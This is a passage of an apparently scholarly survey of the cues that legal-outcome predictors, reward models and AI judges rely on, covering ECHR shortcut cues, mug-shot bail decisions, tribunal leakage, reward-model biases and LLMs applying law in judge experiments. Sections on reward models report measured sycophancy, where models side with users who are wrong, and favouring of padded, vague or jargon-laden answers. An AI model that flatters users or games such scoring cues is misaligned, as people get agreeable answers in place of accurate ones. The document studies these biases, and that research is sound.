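Oral argument raised prediction accuracy by at least ten percentage points for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, but made little difference for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas, Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh. Stiglitz suggests that some justices reveal more in their questions, and that the legal philosophy of others is harder to infer from the documents alone.

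The model got 90% of the cases decided in June right, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May, even though the Court often leaves its most controversial decisions until June. Stiglitz's explanation is that the June cases were controversial but divided the justices along familiar ideological lines. The model got eight of the nine 6–3 cases right, and these often split the conservatives from the liberals. It got only six of the ten 7–2 cases right. This fits the explanation, but Stiglitz didn't measure how far the model's June forecasts depended on ideology.

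One of the model's mistakes also suggests that it relies on ideology. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court had to decide whether a law against false statements to a federal banking agency covered statements that were misleading but not false. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, but they voted to reverse. Stiglitz suspects that the model had learned their usual scepticism towards criminal defendants and gave too little weight to their commitment to the text of statutes.

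The language models that condensed the documents may also have been trained on news or commentary about how the cases ended, so hints of the outcome could have entered their summaries. Stiglitz has posted forecasts for the following term before the decisions came out, which rules out this problem for those cases.

### Surnames, countries and paragraph numbers

Chen's slides were a response to a study by Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling. The study covered the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers trained a separate model for each of nine articles of the Convention, using words and short phrases from the sections of each judgment that set out the procedure and the facts, but not the court's legal reasoning. On average, the models were right 75% of the time. Guessing would have been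 right 50% of the time, because the researchers had selected equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

That test mixed old and new cases. When the researchers trained models for three of the articles on earlier cases and tested them on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. It was lowest when the training and test cases were ten years apart. Some of that drop probably came from the smaller training sets, but the law and the kinds of complaint reaching the court also change over time.

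Chen objected that always guessing "violation" would be right about 80% of the time on the court's real cases. This is a good reason not to use the models' headline accuracy to judge how well they would forecast real cases. But the objection doesn't show that the models learned nothing, because always guessing "violation" would get only half of the balanced cases right.

In another experiment, models given only the surnames of the judges who heard the case were right 65% of the time. The researchers concluded that the judges strongly influence the decision. That would follow more directly if the court assigned judges at random, as many American courts do. But in Strasbourg a seven-judge chamber always includes the judge from the state accused of the violation, so the surnames reveal the country. Judges also serve for limited periods, so the surnames indicate roughly when the court decided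 the case.

In the data on the right to an effective remedy, the Polish judge Lech Garlicki sat in 44 cases, and the chamber found no violation in 38 of them. This might reflect his views, those of the judges who sat with him, or the kinds of complaint that people brought against Poland. The models were trained on the chamber's decisions, not on each judge's vote, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

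Models that use the text can also rely on the country involved. "Chechen Republic" was among the phrases most strongly associated with a violation of the right to life, while "Bosnia and Herzegovina" was associated with a finding of no violation. The court may well have had good legal reasons for its findings against Russia over Chechnya, but a model can match those findings from the place name without identifying the reasons.

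Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, searched for such cues systematically. In one of their datasets, about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on procedural grounds without considering whether there was a violation. The dataset labelled these cases "non-violation". Nearly all of their facts sections began with a stock sentence naming the applicant's representative. The paragraphs in these sections also had lower numbers, because judgments in admissible cases put a separate procedure section before the facts.

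A neural network trained on these texts relied heavily on the paragraph numbers. Santosh and colleagues measured its performance with macro-F1. For each possible outcome, the F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are right with the share of real cases with that outcome that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so a model can't do well by always predicting the most common outcome. The network scored 81 out of 100 on the original test cases but only 51 once the team deleted the paragraph numbers. A network trained without the numbers scored 83, so they weren't needed for good predictions. The original network also relied on the word "represented". Adding it to the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation could reverse the prediction.

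To find more of these cues, the team fitted simple decision trees to the words in the judgments, and an expert on the court marked which of the words used by the trees were legally irrelevant. The team also treated the length of the text and the accused state as distractions. They used adversarial training to reduce the network's reliance on all of these. Extra models are trained to predict the unwanted feature from the network's internal representation of a case, while the network is trained to produce representations that make this prediction fail.

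The team then checked whether the network relied on the paragraphs that legal experts had marked as relevant in a small set of cases. For each case, the team took the paragraphs that most influenced the network's prediction, as many as the experts had marked, and counted how many were the same. For predicting whether there was any violation, the overlap was 30% for the original network and 34% after adversarial training, compared with 28% for paragraphs chosen at random. For predicting which articles the state had violated, it rose from 40% to 46%, compared with 37% for random choice. Adversarial training hardly changed how well the network predicted outcomes.

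So a network could score 81 on predicting outcomes while the paragraphs that influenced it matched the expert's choices little better than chance. These overlaps are rough estimates, because methods for measuring a paragraph's influence are imperfect and nobody had measured how much experts agree with one another. But they give little reason to think that removing the known distractions made the network reason like a lawyer. Santosh and colleagues suspect that it partly shifted to relying on other irrelevant cues that their method had missed.

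### The defendant's face

Unlike the paragraph numbers in the Strasbourg cases, a defendant's appearance could sway a judge. Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug-shot study is the most detailed attempt to find out what a model that predicts judges' decisions learns from appearance. They used records of 51,751 arrests between 2017 and 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes the city of Charlotte. After each arrest, a judge decided whether the defendant would wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, this decision should depend on the risk that the defendant would flee or be arrested again. Judges jailed about 23% of defendants.

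Ludwig and Mullainathan trained one model on defendants' files, which covered the current charge, prior record, age and gender, and another on only the pixels of their mug shots. Given a random jailed defendant and a random released one, the photo model gives the jailed one the higher score 62.5% of the time. That is modestly better than the 50% expected by chance, but these decisions are hard to predict from any information. The photos accounted for nearly half of the predictable variation on one measure and about a quarter on another.

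When defendants were ranked by how likely they were to be jailed, as predicted from their photos, judges jailed the top quarter 20.4 percentage points more often than the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the model had simply detected race or another characteristic that researchers already knew to matter. They controlled for age, gender, race and skin colour, and for how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy raters found the faces. These features explained 22.3% of the variation in the photo model's predictions, but controlling for them barely reduced its ability to predict the judges' decisions. They also showed people pairs of mug shots and paid them for correctly guessing which defendant the judge had jailed. The model still predicted the judges' decisions when these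 guesses were controlled for, so it had detected something that people didn't readily notice.

To find out what that was, they used a program that generates realistic faces. It made small changes to a face that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail, producing pairs of faces that differed in little else. Online participants saw these pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted chance, and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from just above 50% to nearly 70%. When they then described the difference in their own words, many said that one face looked tidier or better groomed. Other participants rated real mug shots for this quality, and the ratings correlated with both the model's predictions and the judges' decisions.

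Ludwig and Mullainathan then repeated the procedure with pairs that were equally well groomed, and participants described one face in each pair as wider, rounder or heavier. Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often, even after controls for demographics and the facial features psychologists had already studied. Jail rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters.

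There are good reasons to trust the correlation. People other than the researchers named the features, which made it less likely that the names reflected what the researchers hoped to see. Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the paper, and the main results were similar in those cases.

It is less certain that the features caused the decisions. Judges could hear from the police, lawyers and relatives, and none of this was in the data. A dishevelled defendant may have been arrested in circumstances that gave the judge a legitimate reason for concern. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither feature seems to be just a stand-in for drug use, mental health or social class, and they tentatively conclude that the face influences judges because they make errors. They also ran an experiment in which ordinary people saw a randomly varied face and a criminal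 record, then made the judge's decision. These people were also more likely to jail defendants who looked less well groomed or less heavy-faced. This is good evidence that people react to such features, though not direct evidence that the county's judges did.

If the judges did react to faces, the photo model is a clear case of inherited reliance. Its designers would have had trouble preventing that reliance with a list of forbidden cues, because even people who worked at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not know about these two features.

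### Phrases that give the result away

Leakage is a particular danger when the input comes from published judgments. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much it helps a model predict decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They collected 13,253 judgments covering 33,158 claims, such as unfair dismissal or unpaid wages. For each claim, the model received a short description and a summary of the facts, both written by language models from the judgment. It had to predict whether the worker would win, lose or get some other result, such as an order for more evidence. The instructions for the summaries were designed to keep the outcome out of them, but human annotators still found signs of it in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims.

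The model's features were the 5,000 most common three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues used a language model to identify 200 that revealed the result, including "claimant failed to", then tested the prediction model with and without them. The table shows their results alongside those of Santosh and colleagues for paragraph numbers. All figures are macro-F1 scores, but the scores for the two courts are not directly comparable because the tribunal model predicted one of three outcomes and the human rights network one of two.

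| Training and testing | Tribunal: 200 phrases | Human rights court: paragraph numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present throughout | 62.3 | 81.2 |
| Cue removed only for testing | 60.9 | 51.2 |
| Cue removed before training | 61.6 | 82.7 |
| Cue alone | 56.1 | not tested |

A model that used only the 200 phrases scored close to the full model. It also beat two doctoral students specialising in employment law, who scored about 51 when given the same summaries and descriptions as the full model. Yet removing the phrases from the full model lowered its score by only 1.4 points, and retraining without them recovered about half of that loss.

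A cue can predict verdicts well on its own but add little if other features carry the same information. Suppose workers win half of 100 claims. Giveaway phrases reveal the outcome of 40 claims and the ordinary facts reveal the outcome of 50, with 35 claims in both groups. A model that uses only the phrases gets those 40 right and, on average, guesses half of the other 60 correctly, for a total of 70. With only the facts it gets 75, and with both it gets 77.5. The phrases therefore add 20 correct predictions to guessing alone, but only 2.5 to a model that already uses the facts.

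Removing a cue at test time shows how much a trained model relies on it, while retraining without the cue shows how well a model could do if it had never had it. The results can be very different, as they were for the paragraph numbers, because a model trained with a convenient cue may put too little weight on the alternatives, and retraining lets it put more weight on them.

Models may still be able to extract genuine legal signals when the giveaway phrases are gone, as Watson and colleagues conclude, but their experiment can't establish this because the list of phrases is unreliable. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The language model's labels matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. Some of the 200 listed phrases may therefore be harmless, and some of the other 4,800 may still give away the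 result.

The model associated one phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", with a win. The phrase may come from a finding that an employer wrongly withheld pay, but it is also a standard way to describe a claim about wages. If such claims usually succeed, the model could have learned the association without the outcome leaking into the text.

Identifying every phrase that reveals the outcome to a model would not show whether tribunals follow the law. A phrase like "claimant failed to" appears in a summary because the tribunal had already rejected the worker's case, so it can't have influenced the decision, whereas an extralegal factor has to affect the judge before the ruling. A model could rely almost entirely on such phrases even if every tribunal had applied the law perfectly.

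The most direct remedy is to train models on documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Medvedeva and others did this for the European Court of Human Rights and found that performance dropped. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the earlier documents may also have lacked facts that the court later relied on. Researchers can rarely train models on such documents for the Employment Tribunal, because workers' claim forms and employers' response forms are largely inaccessible.

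## What reward models trained on human preferences rely on

Ludwig and Mullainathan could not be sure that grooming caused judges' decisions, partly because nobody can rerun a bail hearing with a different face. Reward models are easier to examine because they score any text a researcher gives them. A researcher can pad an answer or remove its bullet points and measure how much the score changes, but it is hard to change one feature without changing others.

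### Changing one cue at a time

The simplest way to check whether a reward model relies on a cue is to compare the average scores of answers with and without it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why this can mislead. Suppose the gloomy answers contain more typing errors than the cheerful ones. A reward model that ignores mood but penalises errors will score the cheerful answers higher on average.

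A cue can also predict the labels in the training data without the trained model using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high as otherwise. Yet by their test, neither of the two models they trained relied on this pattern. One model also made no measurable use of three cues that the other relied on, although both had learned from the same data. They also found many cues that correlate with the labels in a set of preference pairs, but those correlations show only what a reward model could use.

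Counterfactual pairs address both problems. A researcher can ask a language model to rewrite an answer so that it gains or loses the cue but otherwise stays the same. But language models tend to fix other things too. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o rewrote one such review to begin with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

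Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o changed the rewritten review so that it began with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so comparing them with each other gives the right answer, which is that the opening letter makes no difference. Let R be the score, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be answer y rewritten with and without the cue. For an answer that has the cue, the estimated effect is

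R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

If an answer lacks the cue, the rewriting starts by adding it. Averaging the score differences over many answers gives an estimate of how much the cue raises the score.

The proof that this works rests on two assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction, so GPT-4o is as likely to correct spelling when it adds the cue as when it removes it. Second, the side effects add to the score separately from the cue, so correcting an error changes the score by the same amount with or without the cue. In the vowel test, the double rewrite's estimates stayed near the expected effect of zero however many errors the reviews contained, while those of the other two methods drifted away from it.

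On several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. This is a good reason to distrust simple correlations between length and score. But length is harder to isolate than an opening vowel, because a longer version has to contain something extra. GPT-4o may add padding or information, depending on the answer and the instruction, so the result applies to the kind of length that GPT-4o adds.

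### Pairs that people judged too

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used double rewriting to compare reward models with people on the same pairs of answers. They studied five cues: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (validating the user's view) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each cue, they produced two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with more of the cue than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice was the human verdict.

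They then calculated two rates. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the version with more of the cue. Miscalibration is the share in which the model and the human majority choose different versions. People may also prefer the cue, so a high skew isn't a fault in itself and should be compared with the human rate.

Averaged over the five cues, the four reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Structure caused the least conflict, at about 15%, because the models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. For both vagueness and jargon, the models conflicted with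 people on more than half of the pairs.

The models' choices conflicted with people's on more than half of the jargon pairs. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, those two rates would have produced conflict in about 49% of pairs. The models' scores therefore gave no useful indication of which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

For length and sycophancy, some of the conflict probably comes from the human verdicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three judges of each pair, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. Agreement averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, while random choices between the two answers would average 75%. The comparison is rough because participants could also call a tie, but three other people might well have produced a different majority on many of these pairs. The difference in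 skew is stronger evidence, because random choices would pull people's rate towards 50%, yet they chose the longer answer only a third of the time. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the difference in a cue between two answers correlates with which answer is preferred. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Both figures come from the rewritten pairs, in which the answers differ in little except the cue.

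A separate analysis of 2,500 pairs from the training data shows what the models could have learned. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, each cue's correlation with the training label was about the same as its correlation with people's verdicts on the rewritten pairs.

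The models therefore seem to have inherited their reliance on structure from the training labels, which favour it. People who judged new pairs also favoured it. Structure may not even be an incidental cue when the guideline counts good formatting, as HelpSteer2's does.

Jargon is a better example of a model relying on a proxy for merit. Answers with jargon won slightly more often in the training data, where they may also have been better informed, but people usually rejected jargon when the rest of the answer stayed the same. The earlier regression predicts this over-reliance when a model measures merit imperfectly.

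The models reward length and vagueness more than people do, but the labels in the training sample don't. Neither a preference inherited from the labels nor a simple surplus of these cues among the winning responses explains the gap.

All four models learned from the same Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independently trained models would be. The collection combines several datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe its labels as human but don't say how many of them came from people, so some of the reliance may come from labels by AI judges.

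As in the experiments with judges, testing on closely balanced pairs makes a cue look more important than it is in ordinary use. A skew of 60.1% doesn't mean padding would beat a clearly better answer 60.1% of the time.

### When a cue competes with the right answer

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers to test some cues against correctness. It covered three Skywork reward models, one reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one called DeBERTa. All except DeBERTa were close to the state of the art, and one of the Skywork models led a public ranking of reward models.

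The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words on average). A language model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. DeBERTa did no better than guessing on the original answers but did well when the correct one was padded. Several of the newer models did worse with the padded version, because they sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer higher.

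The developers of these newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the correction may have gone too far. If so, the models penalize long answers because of that correction rather than because labellers preferred short ones. For one of the Skywork models that overcorrected, scores still correlated positively with length (0.27) across a broad benchmark. Longer answers there may often have been better, so the model could penalize length and still tend to score them higher.

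To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues compared answers phrased with "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When they hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. When both versions gave the same wrong answer, all five models favoured the confident one, although a sensible guideline would favour the hedge. This could be inherited reliance, if labellers themselves reward confidence, or proxy reliance, if confident answers in the training data are right more often. The researchers did not have people judge the same pairs, so their results don't show which it is.

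Moving the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions also changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option. Labellers would have little reason to prefer an answer for its letter. If the correct options in the training data were unevenly distributed across positions, the cause would be leakage. But a reward model starts as a language model, and may keep biases it acquired before it was trained on preference data.

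### Recognising where an answer came from

Fein and colleagues also looked for signs that reward models recognise which language model wrote an answer. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and compared this with the scores from the five reward models. The average strength of the correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12 for each reward model, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, which means that typicality accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the answers rank. These correlations come from ordinary answers, so a language model's typical style may simply accompany better content.

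Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, addressed the question more directly by varying a reward model's training data. They trained the same small model on 25 different subsets of a dataset, with each preference pair included in 20 subsets and absent from five. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability the model gave to the human choice when the pair was in its training data, minus the average when it was not. They then fitted a second model to find which features of a pair predicted how strongly it was memorised.

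In the PRISM dataset, people compared answers from 21 chatbots. A reward model trained on these comparisons wasn't given the chatbots' names, but it could detect their habits from the text. The identity of the chatbots was among the strongest predictors of how well the model matched people's choices. When a usually popular chatbot lost, the model was somewhat less accurate on pairs it had trained on and much less accurate on pairs it hadn't. It had apparently learned to score certain chatbots' answers higher and memorised the exceptions in its training data.

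People also tended to prefer the chatbots that the reward model scored highly, so a chatbot's style may be a proxy for real quality. Relying on style is leakage to the extent that the model recognises habits that had nothing to do with why the answers won. Either way, style helps little when both answers come from the same chatbot, and the reward model did worse on such pairs.

In the second dataset, Community Alignment, the answers at each turn all come from one chatbot. The reward model did much worse there on unseen pairs from users with no more than secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as memorisation of how the dataset was built. But both answers in a pair go to the same user, so the recruitment wave can't by itself raise one score above the other. These users may have made different choices, which the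 model could learn only by training on those choices. The users did not differ from others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but neither comparison rules out different tastes.

The results were consistent with the reward model using length as a proxy. It predicted unseen pairs well when the longer or more complex answer won, but had to memorise pairs in which the shorter or simpler one won. In PRISM, the pairs that depended most on memorisation often had very short winning answers, sometimes a single word. The model also predicted unseen pairs well when people preferred the answer that did what the user asked, but had to memorise pairs in which they preferred a refusal.

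Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about particular features are associations. The second model explained between a third and two-thirds of the variation in the figures it was fitted to, and the estimates for unseen pairs rest on only five training runs each. A smaller experiment with a larger reward model led to the same conclusions.

### Scoring a solution without its problem

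In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for mathematics by deleting the problem and leaving only the proposed solution. This usually changed the scores less than deleting part of the solution did.

They also tested whether the reward models could still pick good solutions when the problem was removed from their input. In one experiment, a language model solved 64.4% of problems on average across four benchmarks. Generating 16 solutions to each problem and keeping the one with the highest reward raised this to 66.5%, or to 66.1% when the reward model was not given the problem. In a second experiment, with a weaker solver, a different reward model and eight solutions per problem, selection raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%, or to 32.2% without the problem. Removing the problem reduced the improvement by about a fifth in the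 first experiment and nearly 30% in the second.

Attaching the wrong problem lowered accuracy more than deleting the problem did. Accuracy fell to 65.4% in the first experiment and to 24.0% in the second, which was slightly worse than not selecting at all. So the reward models compared the solution with the problem when they had both. Solutions also tend to repeat the problem's numbers and make the question clear, so deleting the problem may remove little information.

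Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly assess whether the text is consistent. Consistency is a plausible proxy for correctness, because a coherent solution is more likely to be right. The models probably didn't inherit this reliance on consistency from people, because they learned from labels marking solutions as correct or incorrect, not from people's preferences. The results therefore don't show that reward models trained on preferences ignore the question.

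### Whether people teach reward models to flatter

Sycophancy is a good test of whether reward models inherit their reliance on a cue from people, because the obvious explanation is that people like to hear they are right, so they choose answers that agree with them, and reward models learn to do the same. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. According to Fein and colleagues, Sharma's team found that preference models often favoured answers that agreed with the user over correct ones.

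Fein and colleagues repeated the test with their five reward models. They kept only questions on which a model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6 billion) | 43% | 84% |
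| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8 billion) | 24% | 96% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The Allen Institute model shows the clearest deference, since it favored the user's answer nearly always when it was right and usually when it was wrong. DeBERTa's results are harder to interpret because it rejected the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it. Much of its error must therefore come from something other than deference.

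The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but start from different language models. When a user was wrong, they sided with the user 24% to 43% of the time, depending on the model. Preference labels alone can't explain that range, so the underlying language model also matters, perhaps because a more capable one is better at detecting the user's errors.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the supposed source of the problem in three datasets of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between answers that usually come from different chatbots. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, researchers recruited people in five countries to capture differences in values.

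A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader also judged whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic. In a check on 299 examples, it matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

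| Margin in favour of agreement | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people do not generally prefer flattery. The preference for agreement is small overall, often appears where agreement is appropriate, and varies with the kind of claim and how the dataset was collected. High stakes raised the margin from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but lowered it from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

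The overall margins look small partly because many pairs contain two equally agreeable answers. When one answer was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. A reward model could learn to favor agreeable answers from a 59% tendency, although the pairs weren't built to differ only in agreeableness, so the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

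The results suggest two routes to sycophancy. Chatbot Arena's large margin for invalid moral claims points to inherited reliance, because voters there seem to have liked validation they should not have received. The other route is proxy reliance. Labellers can be right to choose the answer that agrees when a claim is valid, but if valid claims are common in the data and the reward model can't reliably distinguish them from invalid ones, it may learn to reward agreement in general. Asking labellers to resist flattery would not prevent this.

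Two other findings fit this mixed account. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time and reward models did so slightly less often, so the models were not amplifying a general human preference for sycophancy. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on Community Alignment and PRISM and found that measures of sycophancy contributed little to the models' performance. The models even did worse on unseen pairs in which only the winning answer accepted the user's framing without question. People in Community Alignment barely favoured agreement, so a reward model could learn little preference for it from their choices.

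None of this directly tests whether labels cause sycophancy. A direct test would require training otherwise identical reward models on data with and without the preference for agreement. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers had few instructions to follow, so even a clear preference for agreement would rarely have violated one.

### Signs that the criteria get through

Some of these results also show reward models following the criteria. The best Skywork model resisted a user's wrong suggestion about three-quarters of the time, and the mathematics models usually helped select more correct solutions. In Buyl and colleagues' comparison, reward models often departed from a set of principles less than the human labels did.

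*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the idea that reward models mainly respond to style. It uses 2,830 questions from people whose needs were on record. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met those needs and one that deliberately did not. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, but for meeting the person's needs, the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

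Ma and colleagues then tested whether style alone could identify the better answer. They trained two simple classifiers on pairs from the benchmark itself. One used only how often each answer contained 150 common words such as "the" and "of", and the other used five measures, including length and punctuation. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy on new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They also had a language model paraphrase every answer, which changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the reward models respond to meaning rather than surface wording.

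The paraphrase result is good evidence that exact wording matters little, but it doesn't rule out other cues. The paraphrases varied vocabulary and syntax, so the model could still have preferred long or well-organised answers. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual choices change in both directions.

The comparison with the style classifiers is weaker. Three of the six reward models scored between 59.5% and 62.0% on the original answers, below the classifiers' average of about 63.5%, and the best reached 68.0%. The classifiers had the advantage of training on the same kind of pairs, so this doesn't show that the reward models used style. But their accuracy alone can't show that they used anything better. Several of the same models also score higher in the paper's main results. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averages about 68.5% there and 62.0% in the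 paraphrase test.

The reward models in these tests were not given the person's needs, so they could not have applied those criteria directly. Ma and colleagues attribute the models' success to an overlap between what one person wants and what most people find helpful. Human raters scored the answers that ignored a person's needs 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness, which supports this explanation. Many labelling guidelines include helpfulness, so favouring the more helpful answer still counts as following a criterion.

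## AI judges that are given the rules

Reward models have to infer the criteria from verdicts, but a developer can give an AI judge the criteria directly by putting a statute, a precedent or a grading guideline in the prompt and asking for a verdict under it. The AI judge may still give weight to other things in the case, as human judges sometimes do even with the law in front of them.

### A war-crimes appeal

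In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave federal judges a simulated war-crimes appeal that has since been used to test AI judges. The appeal was based on a real case from an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood question of law, and each judge had 55 minutes to decide. Across four versions of the appeal, precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic for reasons with no legal bearing on the appeal. The judges were swayed more by the defendant than by precedent.

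The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors had predicted in a survey that it would have a stronger effect than the defendant. The rates at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools and found that the students responded to the precedent but not to the defendant.

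In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. They then tried to make it behave more like the judges. In some prompts they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in others they told it to take sympathy into account. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran edited, suggests that this tendency is embedded in the model's architecture. A few unsuccessful prompts can't establish that, because the cause could just as well be GPT-4o's training.

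GPT-4o's decisions were not affected by the defendant, which is clearly what the stated criteria require. Its response to the precedent is harder to assess, because Spamann and Klöhn deliberately made the precedent weak. A judge can give a weak precedent little weight without ignoring the law, so a model that follows it closely may be giving it too much authority.

Only about eight of the 31 judges read each of the four versions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of precedent. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports no precedent effects in a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries. The judges' weak response to precedent in this kind of case is therefore unlikely to be due to the small sample.

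### Which state's law applies

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more technical problem. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident with links to both states. Some were asked to decide as a court in Wyoming, which has a clear rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. Others were asked to decide as a court in South Dakota, which has an open standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute applies. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

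Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 in a 2026 follow-up. GPT-5 applied the correct law in 100% of cases under both the rule and the standard, while the human judges did so in 52%. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did.

A score of 52% on a choice between two states could come from consistent habits as well as from guessing. Klerman and Spamann found that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Since the researchers varied which state's law was correct, a judge who always chose the law without the cap would be right about half the time. In a later summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023), they add that judges who were supposed to apply the open standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule instead. A judge who always did so would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, so again right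 about half the time.

In the second experiment, sympathy for one of the parties had no detectable effect. The human judges either favoured plaintiffs in general or applied the wrong test, whereas in the first experiment they responded to a legally irrelevant feature of the defendant. The two experiments therefore don't show one consistent human weakness that AI judges lack.

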